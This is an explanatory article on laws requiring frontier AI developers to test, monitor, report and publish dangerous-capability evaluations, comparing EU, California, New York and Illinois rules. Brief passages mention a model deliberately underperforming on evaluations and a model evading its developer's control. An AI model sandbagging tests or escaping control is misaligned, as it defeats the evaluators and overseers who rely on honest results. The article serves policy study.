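# Mandatory monitoring and publication of dangerous-capability evaluations by AI developers

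## What a duty to evaluate, monitor and publish consists of

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, began running these tests voluntarily and decided how much of the results to disclose. Governments are now writing parts of that practice into law. Some laws require a developer to publish how it tests, some require it to warn an official body when something goes wrong, and some require an outside audit. A law can impose any of these obligations without the others, and much of the confusion about the subject comes from treating them as one.

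### What the tests measure

Developers need tests because a model's abilities come from training, not from explicit programming. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that developers do not know what a system can do until they try it, and sometimes not even then. It quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who called predicting a future model's abilities "a fun guessing game".

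*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes dangerous-capability evaluations, which assess how far a model is capable of causing extreme harm, from alignment evaluations, which assess how far it has a propensity to do so. The paper defines extreme harm as damage on the scale of tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars, or a comparable social and political upheaval. Its list of nine dangerous capabilities includes obvious ones, such as cyber-offence and weapons acquisition, and some that look harmless on their own, such as planning over long horizons or telling a test apart from real use. Its rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues aims its developer did not intend. A capability finding is therefore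 conditional on one of these assumptions, and can be alarming even if the model has never harmed anyone.

Barnett and Thiergart describe a four-step evaluation procedure. Evaluators first identify a way the model could cause harm. They then design a proxy task, a safe stand-in for a harmful act such as releasing a pathogen. Next, they try to get the model to do the proxy task. If the model succeeds, that triggers some action, such as holding back the release.

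Proxy tasks come in three common kinds. The cheapest is the question set, or benchmark, which is a fixed list of questions, usually marked automatically. Evaluators can give the same list to different models and compare their scores. *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes a benchmark of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. A question set mostly measures what a model knows rather than what it can do.

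In an agent task, the evaluator gives the model tools and a goal, such as a command line and a mock company network to break into, and lets it take as many steps as it needs. Harmless tasks can also be informative. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention. They argue that benchmarks can both overstate and understate what a model does in real use, because they favour tasks that are short, cheap and easy to specify and grade.

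The third kind of evaluation, the uplift trial, tests people. Researchers divide volunteers into two groups, give one the model, and compare how well each does. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* gives the example of a biology trial in which both groups attempt steps of a laboratory protocol and the control group has only web search. The difference between their results indicates how much risk the model adds. The Forum and the non-profit Sentinel Bio are also paying for a large study of this kind, in which non-experts attempt expert-level work in a real laboratory. Such trials come closest to answering the question that governments care about, but they are slow.

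Evaluation results depend on elicitation, the work that evaluators put into drawing out the most a model can do through better prompts, tools, extra training or repeated attempts. They also depend on safeguards, the measures that limit a model in use, such as refusal training, filters and account checks. Evaluators can test with safeguards off to find the upper limit of the capability, or with them on to see what an ordinary user could get. Success on a test is stronger evidence than failure. A model that breaks into a mock network has demonstrated that ability, whereas a failure shows only that one team using one set of methods could not get the model to do it. Barnett and Thiergart argue that concluding from such a failure that the model is safe requires assumptions that developers seldom state: that the evaluators thought of every relevant threat, that no model could do the real task without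 being able to do the test task, and that the elicitation was good enough.

They think developers could perhaps justify those assumptions for misuse by humans, if evaluators get more access than any attacker will have, such as a version of the model without safety training. They do not see how anyone could currently justify them for a model acting on its own, partly because the model might deliberately underperform. So a statute that requires only testing specifies little about what developers must do.

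### Six acts, and one model taken through them

A complete duty has six parts. The developer tests the model, watches it in use, keeps a record, reports to an authority, publishes, and submits to somebody else's judgement. An invented case makes this easier to follow. A company called Larkfield has trained a model called Heron and worries that criminals of modest skill could use it to break into hospital networks. (The numbers are as invented as the company.)

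Larkfield first gives Heron 500 questions about software flaws, then gives it tools and has it attack a mock hospital network. Heron takes over the network in 6 of 20 attempts with safeguards off and in none with them on. Larkfield has a published safety framework that states which risks it tests for, the thresholds it sets and what it will do when a model reaches one. METR, a research organisation that evaluates models, counts twelve real companies with such a framework in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Larkfield's threshold is success in a quarter of attempts without human help. Heron exceeds it with safeguards off, so Larkfield tightens its filters and account checks before releasing the model.

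The next step is post-deployment monitoring, which means continuing to observe a model in use. Shevlane and colleagues say it is needed because users find applications and ways of prompting that no one foresaw, and because developers keep changing the model after release. Four months after release, Larkfield notices customers connecting Heron to a commercial network scanner that its own testers never tried. It repeats the test with the scanner attached, and Heron now succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts with safeguards off and in 5 of 20 with them on.

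The other acts are worth little unless Larkfield also records which version of Heron it tested, with which tools and over how many attempts, and who approved the release and on what grounds. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that most risk-management standards treat recording and reporting, and likewise monitoring and review, as activities that run across every stage of the process. The six acts similarly overlap and repeat, as when Larkfield returned to testing because of its monitoring.

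Larkfield then reports the new result to an authority, including technical detail that officials need but that could also help attackers. It publishes a less detailed version in a transparency report, a public summary of a model's evaluations and risks that developers often call a system card. This version gives the scores but leaves out the method of attack. How much to leave out is contested. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) proposes three levels of disclosure to balance the benefit of openness against the danger that the information helps someone do harm.

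Last, a regulator, a court or an independent verifier (an outside body that checks a developer's tests, claims or compliance) judges Larkfield's work. The verifier might ask questions that Larkfield cannot settle by publishing more, such as why the first round of tests left out a scanner that any hospital contractor owns, or whether a quarter of attempts was ever a sensible threshold.

### When a law leaves an act out

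The clearest real example of a partial duty is the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies developing very large models to give the government the results of red-team tests, in which people probe a model for flaws, often by playing the attacker (Federal Register, 2023). The tests were to follow guidance that a federal standards agency had not yet written. Until that guidance existed, companies had to hand over the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" in certain areas, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication.

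The word "any" made this a duty to report without a duty to test. Had the interim clause applied to Larkfield, it would have had to report its 6 out of 20 to the government. A rival that never built a mock network would have had nothing to report on this point and would still have complied in full, and an official comparing the two files might well have thought the rival's model was safer. The clause therefore gave developers a reason not to test, though the large ones probably had enough reasons of their own to continue.

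Without a duty to monitor, the scanner result goes undiscovered, and Larkfield's published score with safeguards on stays at a reassuring zero. With a duty to report but none to publish, officials can act, but the reports don't reach hospitals deciding whether to buy Heron or researchers who could have spotted the missing scanner. The rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 to carry out the order required reporting without publication. Companies would have reported every quarter, and the department would have treated everything they sent as confidential (Federal Register, 2024).

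If developers must publish their evaluations but nobody has to judge them, the public gets plenty of information, but the developer has chosen the tests, the threshold and the wording. *FUSE* (2026), a proposal for a common way of scoring dangerous capabilities, describes existing evaluations, including system cards, as specific to one vendor or one capability, or as separate measurements that cannot be combined into a single profile. Barnett and Thiergart would legally require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development would stop if these were inadequate. This rule is demanding, since they think developers cannot currently justify many of the assumptions, and there is reason to doubt that governments will ever halt a company over an unproven assumption.

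Some recent draft bills combine most of these duties. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated in Congress. Covered developers would have to test for serious risks, publish safety plans and a public report on each new model, and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Registered outside evaluators would regularly review the developers. The law firm's summary lists no general duty to monitor models in use, though in practice developers would need to do some monitoring to find the incidents they must report.

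### What a model could do, and what has happened

Larkfield's message to the authority about the scanner was a capability report, which described what Heron could do under stated conditions. Suppose that two months later a customer uses Heron to get into a clinic's booking server. Larkfield must then send an incident report describing when the event occurred, whom it affected and what failed. Several laws define events of this kind as critical safety incidents and set a deadline for reporting them.

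*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists evidence that a system can do something dangerous separately from concrete harms among the things developers should disclose. The entry on harms covers deaths, damage to critical infrastructure and other incidents, including near misses. The paper also notes that the AI Incident Database, a public collection with more than 2,000 reports at the time, records only tangible harms from systems in use, so it does not track anticipated risks or vulnerabilities. An authority that read only incident reports would not learn of Heron's skill until the incident at the clinic was reported.

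This difference affects when a reporting deadline starts. An incident happens on a date, and the law can set a deadline that runs from its discovery. A capability may have existed since training ended, and the developer learns of it only when someone runs the right test, so the drafter has to choose whether the deadline runs from the completion of a test, the crossing of a threshold, or the release. Anthropic's draft would give an outside evaluator who finds an "imminent enumerated risk" 72 hours to report it, which is close to a capability report with an incident report's deadline.

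Incident reports and capability reports are easy to confuse. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) uses "activity" in its headline and "capabilities" in its description of the same bill. A single event can also call for both reports. Frontier models have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Such an attack is an incident, and it is also better evidence of a capability than most tests provide.

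### From promises to statutes

The first commitments were voluntary. In 2023 several leading developers promised the US government that they would report "their AI systems' capabilities, limitations, and areas of appropriate and inappropriate use" (quoted in Kolt et al.). That September the first company published a safety framework. The Biden order followed on 30 October and required reporting for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. CIO Dive reported a senior official's understanding that the threshold would cover no system then on the market. The Commerce Department sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed requiring quarterly reports that September.

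At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and METR records that four more joined later. These commitments remained in place after President Trump revoked the American order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). The revocation removed the basis for the proposed quarterly reports.

The first binding law then came from the European Union, whose AI Act has a Code of Practice that spells out its requirements for general-purpose models. California was the first American state to follow, with a statute that took effect in January 2026. *United States*, a survey of the new rules by the lawyer Tam, describes the statute as requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois adds the sixth act by requiring annual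 independent audits from 2028.

The US federal government has so far relied mainly on voluntary measures. An executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary testing and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models (quoted in NPR, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). The accord that six technology chiefs signed with President Trump in September is also voluntary. But pressure to go further is building. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, written on 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious bills, before Congress or in draft, that would each create a federal regulator with power to block dangerous models. They also report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

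## Whether to make disclosure compulsory

A frontier developer knows a great deal about its model that outsiders cannot find out. It has the version without safeguards, the results of tests it chose not to publish and the records of how customers use the product. Outsiders can test the released model, but usually only with its filters on. If the model helps somebody attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm, though they may never have bought anything from the developer. The basic case for compulsory disclosure is that the developer does not bear all the harm that withholding information can cause, and the people who would bear it are in no position to bargain for the information.

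A company that volunteers information one year can also withhold it the next. Voluntary reports sometimes come late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Reports can also be too vague to hold anyone to. Two studies from December 2025 give some idea of how common these problems are.

### What developers disclose when the choice is theirs

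*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria were adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and covered how each company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

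The low marks alone prove little, because companies in a young field were bound to do badly against practices that the nuclear industry took decades to develop, and because the benchmark comes from an earlier paper whose lead author also worked on this study. A more useful figure is 54%, the mark a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. That is three times the median, and some developer has already made each of the commitments it would require. The gap is widest in governance, where matching the best would earn 75% and the median company gets 20%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

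The frameworks are also vaguely worded. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Some revisions weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues assessed documents rather than conduct, so a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests, but outsiders can hold it only to what it wrote down.

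*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from training data and water use to risk evaluations and reports of misuse. The average score was 37 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Meta's score fell by 29 points in a year and OpenAI's by 14.

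Some of the drop from 58 to 41 comes from changes to the assessment, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The team rewrote many of the indicators, added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI, and had to gather the information itself for six companies. Some reversals are still clear. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The rise in 2024 came largely because the team requested reports, and companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each. When the team asked again in 2025, some important companies did not send a report.

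Companies tend to publish evaluation results, but outsiders often cannot reproduce them or see how the developer got them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Such overlap inflates scores because the model has already seen the answers. All five Frontier Model Forum members that Wan and colleagues scored ranked in the middle. The researchers suspect that large developers want to avoid a conspicuously low rank and have little to gain from a high one.

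### Why firms might disclose without a law

Economists have a well-known reason to doubt that disclosure needs to be compulsory. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981, describing a process now called unravelling.

Suppose the safety of firms' products is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each firm knows its own score but buyers know only the spread. If no firm publishes its score, buyers' best guess for each is the average, 50. That undervalues every firm above 50, so those firms publish. Buyers now know that any silent firm scores between 0 and 50, and they assume 25. Firms between 25 and 50 then gain by publishing too. The estimate for the rest drops to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on until only a firm at zero has nothing to gain from publishing.

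Milgrom (1981) proves a general version in *Good News and Bad News*. A salesman holds several pieces of data about his product and can conceal any of them but cannot lie. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to reveal everything that matters to the purchase.

The proof assumes that buyers know the seller has the information. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, drop that assumption, and disclosure stops before every tested firm has published. Suppose 100 firms have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers cannot tell which 50 have tested their products. The 25 tested firms that score above 50 publish. That leaves 75 silent firms, of which 25 are tested and average 25, and 50 are untested and average 50. Buyers who reason correctly now put a silent firm at about 42, rather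 than the 25 they would assume if every firm had tested. The few tested firms between 42 and 50 then publish, and the estimate settles at about 41. Firms that know they are worse than that stay silent and "ride on the coattails" of those that never tested. Even if nine firms in ten had tested, the estimate would stop falling at about 24.

It is common knowledge that the large AI developers test for cyberattack skills, but outsiders don't know whether Larkfield, the invented developer of the previous section, gave its model Heron a commercial network scanner in its tests. Larkfield hasn't said, which could mean that it got a bad result or that it has no result to report.

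Other assumptions fail as well. Milgrom notes that his buyer must be able to check even the statement "I have reported everything I know", which no customer of an AI company can do. He also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data. In one equilibrium, the salesman then reports only the most favourable items. A system card with dozens of test results lets a developer do the same, since few readers will notice which tests are missing.

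The argument also assumes that buyers will punish bad news, but a hospital that buys nothing from Larkfield has no purchases to cut. Some customers might welcome an alarming score, because a model that is good at breaking into networks is probably good at other technical work. Unravelling explains why firms publish their best results, and perhaps why the big developers avoid the bottom of the transparency table, but it gives little reason to expect them to volunteer the results that governments most want.

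### A duty to reveal can discourage looking

Polinsky and Shavell accept that compulsory disclosure is better for the public given what firms already know, but they worry that it may discourage firms from learning more. In their model, a firm can pay to learn how much harm its product will do, or save the money and stay ignorant. A firm that pays can publish a good result and withhold a bad one if disclosure is voluntary, but must publish either if disclosure is compulsory.

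The earlier numbers show how much this can matter. Assume that a firm's reward rises in step with the score buyers attribute to it, and that half of the firms have tested. Under voluntary disclosure, buyers attribute a score of 41 to an untested firm. A tested firm can expect about 59 on average, because it discloses its score if it is above 41 and otherwise passes as untested. Testing is therefore worth about 17 points. Under compulsory disclosure, buyers believe a firm that says it has not tested, so they attribute a score of 50 to it. A tested firm can also expect 50, since good and bad results cancel out, so testing is worth nothing. In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, testing keeps some value because a firm that knows its risk can set a better price, but that value is always less than under the voluntary rule.

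They conclude that either rule can leave society better off, and they admit that they found no neat description of when each one does.

Larkfield would feel this pressure when somebody proposed running the hospital attack again with the scanner attached. A bad result would have to go into the public report, where it could reduce sales and attract regulators. Larkfield could agree to the test but make 20 attempts instead of 200, give the model poor instructions and report truthfully that Heron failed. A developer can put less effort into elicitation without dropping any test from the list. This seems the most serious form of the problem for AI, and a published report would barely show it.

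Some features of the model make the objection weaker for AI than it looks. Under the voluntary rule, all the extra information the public gets is favourable, because firms withhold the rest. That helps a shopper who would otherwise avoid a safe product, but it does little for an official who wants to learn about dangerous AI systems. Firms in the model also have no reason to test except to inform buyers and set prices, whereas AI developers need to know what their products can do to sell them, and their own safety frameworks tie decisions to test results.

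On the other hand, firms in the model decide how much care to take before they learn the level of harm, so the model leaves out what a firm does privately with bad news. Larkfield tightened its filters because of a test. If a duty to publish had deterred it from running that test, the filters would have stayed loose, and a candid report would not have helped the public.

Polinsky and Shavell show that under strict liability, where a firm pays for all the harm its product causes however careful it was, buyers no longer need the information, so mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect. Under negligence, where a careful firm pays nothing, the original problem remains. But strict liability is a poor substitute for disclosure when the harm is extreme, because victims might be unable to trace an attack to a particular model and a company cannot pay more than it owns.

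### Would a duty to test solve it?

One reply is to make testing compulsory too. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a government that could perfectly regulate how firms gather information should also make them disclose it, but they doubt that regulators know enough to regulate testing this well. They cite American rules for bicycles and mattresses. Bicycle manufacturers must test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and need not test how long the cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not for longer, and need not test whether the smoke is poisonous.

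An AI model is harder to test than a mattress because it gains new abilities with each version and people keep finding new tools to attach to it. The economist Roland Fryer describes the general problem as asymmetric information: a regulator often cannot observe the true costs or daily behaviour of the party it regulates, and that party, knowing this, behaves strategically. An official can check that Larkfield ran a test for cyberattack abilities, but it is much harder to check that Larkfield made a serious effort to find them.

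A law can still make half-hearted testing harder. It can require developers to test a version without refusal training, record the tools and number of attempts, and let outside evaluators test the model themselves. Rules about effort should go out of date more slowly than a fixed list of tests. A duty to test doesn't guarantee a thorough search, but it stops a developer from claiming that it never looked for dangerous capabilities, and it closes the loophole that the Biden order left for companies that ran no tests.

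### What publication did to factory pollution

Little evidence exists yet on whether compulsory publication changes what AI companies do, because the laws are new. The best-known precedent is the US Toxics Release Inventory. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories above a certain size must report every year how many pounds of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures for each plant. The law that created the inventory did not limit releases.

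The inventory's first figures came out in 1989, and reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half over roughly the next decade. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that publicly traded companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the figures were first published. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices had fallen most later cut their emissions by more than others in their industries.

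Publication probably does not explain the whole decline. Nobody had comparable figures from before the inventory, and factories faced other pressures at the same time. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and the EPA ran a separate voluntary programme to cut 17 of the chemicals. The factories also supplied their own numbers. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with the EPA's air monitors, which did not always show the large drops that companies had claimed. In addition, a factory that falls just below the reporting threshold disappears from the data, which looks like a fall to zero. Lori Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, estimated that this could account for up to 40% of the recorded decline in Massachusetts.

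The evidence from drinking water is cleaner. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) estimated that requiring larger water utilities to mail customers an annual quality report cut those utilities' violations in Massachusetts by between 30% and 44%. But a violation is a breach of a legal limit, so these customers were learning whether their supplier had met a standard that someone else had set.

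Publication probably does change conduct, but by less than the inventory's headline figure suggests. The inventory also had advantages that AI evaluations lack. A pound of lead is the same in every factory, so neighbours and investors could quickly rank the polluters. Developers' cyber scores come from different tests, tools and thresholds, so hardly anyone can rank them. Self-reporting and thresholds would raise much the same doubts about AI disclosures as they do about the inventory.

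### Disclosure as a first step, and its critics

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) probably gives the fullest case for compulsory disclosure. It came out of a study of how California should govern AI, which Governor Gavin Newsom asked three scholars to lead in September 2024. Its approach is "trust but verify". Because developers have most of the expertise, the state would let them manage the risks but make them publish information to clear standards, and would arrange for others to check it. The checks include independent evaluations, legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and a system for reporting harm after release.

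Much of their argument is that disclosure gives legislatures better evidence for writing rules later. A legislature may act too late if it waits for proof of harm, but it may fix the wrong rules in place if it writes detailed ones now. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) applies this reasoning to the Californian statute that followed. It calls the statute a critical first step that should not be "the final chapter", and argues that the state should strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. On this view, one should judge a disclosure law partly by what the government learns from it.

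Anthropic argued for a legal duty in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025). It proposed requiring only the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a system card, and making false statements about compliance unlawful. It suggested cut-offs such as $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research and capital. It wanted a law because leading developers already published such documents but could stop as their models grew more powerful. A company that already pays to publish them also stands to gain when its competitors must do the same, but the two studies of voluntary practice support the concern that developers could backslide.

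Some advocates of light regulation also support compulsory disclosure. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* objects to approving models as governments approve drugs, arguing that a drug's chemistry is fixed and its risks are measurable, whereas a language model can respond unpredictably to a nearly infinite range of inputs. That is a fair argument against treating approval as proof of safety. The same unpredictability limits what disclosure can achieve, because publishing a test result does not make it a better predictor of unknown behaviour. Continued monitoring after release is therefore more important under either approach.

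Other critics think disclosure rules require too little of developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that no law in force requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* adds that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years, and that no external standard prevented this. ARI (2026) wants the federal government to set minimum standards for every published framework and require independent assurance that developers meet them. Newsom has moved in the same direction. Rubio-Licht's *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (2026) reports that on 18 November he proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight and emergency powers to shut systems down.

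ARI is right that a developer can comply with a pure disclosure law by publishing a poor framework and following it faithfully. Minimum standards would close that gap, provided that someone knows what to require. Supporters of disclosure have a point here, because so much of the measurement is unsettled. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar problem in a blueprint for federal law, whose obligations, including comparable transparency reports and outside audits, depend on prerequisites that the blueprint does not state. A legislature that orders comparable reports will not get them until there is an agreed way to test.

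### Cost, conflicting rules and paperwork

The International Center for Law & Economics holds that regulation should correct a demonstrated market failure, and only when the benefits exceed the costs. It warns that prescriptive rules often fail that test when regulators know little about a new technology. This is a stronger argument against detailed safety rules than against disclosure, which can help regulators learn more. The cost of disclosure also falls on few companies for now. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026), only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold that California, New York and Illinois share. Analysts expect about 30 models to exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so a duty written for a few very rich companies could reach much smaller ones if nobody adjusts the threshold.

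The fear of conflicting state laws is better supported, at least for AI in general. Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) counts more than 1,500 AI bills before state legislatures this year. Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), an essay in an AI policy newsletter, says a true patchwork of state laws is possible and perhaps likely. It also complains that legislators now call almost any bill a "transparency" bill because the word sounds gentler than "regulation".

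The rules for frontier developers vary much less. The three state laws are similar enough that OpenAI, which endorsed the Illinois law, described them as the beginnings of "a de facto national framework". *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that they still differ on incident reporting. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California varies the deadline with severity. Such differences are a nuisance for compliance departments, and a federal law could remove them, but they are hardly a reason to have no disclosure duty at all.

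The complaint about empty paperwork is harder to answer, because a badly drafted law can encourage it. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own safety framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. A promise to "consider" appropriate measures is much harder to break than a promise to pause at a stated score. The penalty therefore gives lawyers a reason to remove the specific commitments that make a framework worth reading, unless the law also specifies what a framework must contain.

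## What the laws now require

The American state laws on frontier AI list the subjects that a safety framework must cover but let the developer decide what to promise about each. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable models regardless of what they promise in their frameworks. This is the largest difference between the two approaches, and it leads to several smaller ones.

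California acted first. Governor Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024, then approved its successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and a California Assembly committee analysis calls it a "very light-touch approach". New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, but replaced the text before it took effect with one modelled on California's. The new version applies from 1 January 2027, as does Illinois's SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that many of SB 315's duties begin only in 2028.

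### Who is covered, and by what

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* advises companies to first work out whether they are a "frontier developer" or a "large frontier developer". The definitions match almost word for word in California's SB 53 (archived online by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

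A frontier developer is one that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that only uses, hosts or builds on another developer's model is not a frontier developer, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York.

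The AI Act's compute threshold is ten times lower. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can designate other models. The rules apply to any developer that places such a model on the EU market, regardless of its revenue or home country.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
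|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In effect** | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models; testing duties for those with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
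| **What must be tested** | What the developer's own framework promises | Same | Same | The Act requires state-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing; the Code names four risks |
| **What is published** | Framework; transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form; audit report | The Act requires a summary of training content; the Code adds summaries of the framework and Model Report where needed for safety |
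| **What goes to an authority** | Critical safety incidents; summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Same, plus a disclosure statement every two years | Same, plus a yearly disclosure statement | Notice that a model meets the threshold; serious incidents; under the Code, the framework and Model Report |
| **Incident deadlines** | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days in the Code, depending on the harm |
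| **Maximum penalties** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million, in the engrossed bill | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The penalties given for Illinois come from a text of the bill that the Illinois General Assembly published before final passage. In all three states, the penalties for breaking the reporting and publication rules apply only to large developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million must also report critical safety incidents, but the penalties don't apply to it. This is an odd result for laws about dangerous models, because a young company can raise billions for computing power long before it earns $500 million.

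The biggest companies face much higher maximum fines in the EU than in the United States. A developer with $20 billion in annual turnover could face an EU fine of up to $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, although a developer could commit several.

### A duty to test that the developer writes for itself

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased models and the risks of internal use. The law doesn't prescribe a particular test, but the developer must comply with what it wrote. If Larkfield, the invented developer from the earlier sections, promises to attack a mock hospital network before every release, it breaks the law if it skips the attack.

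New York requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. New York's wording gives officials better grounds to reject a vague document. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can also issue rules without another vote in the legislature, including rules that add reporting or publication requirements. California gave its officials no comparable general power.

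The state laws also define danger narrowly. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
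- evade the control of its developer or user.

Larkfield originally worried that criminals of modest skill would use its model, Heron, to break into hospitals. Because humans would direct such a cyberattack, it may well fall outside the definition, however much damage it does. A sensible developer would include these attacks in its framework anyway, but the statute does not clearly require Larkfield to do so.

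Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice requires every signatory to examine four risks: cyber-offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cyber-offence includes cases where a model helps a criminal attack a hospital.

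Article 53 applies to general-purpose models more widely. Their providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties. A company can comply with Article 53 without evaluating its model for dangerous capabilities.

### When a report falls due

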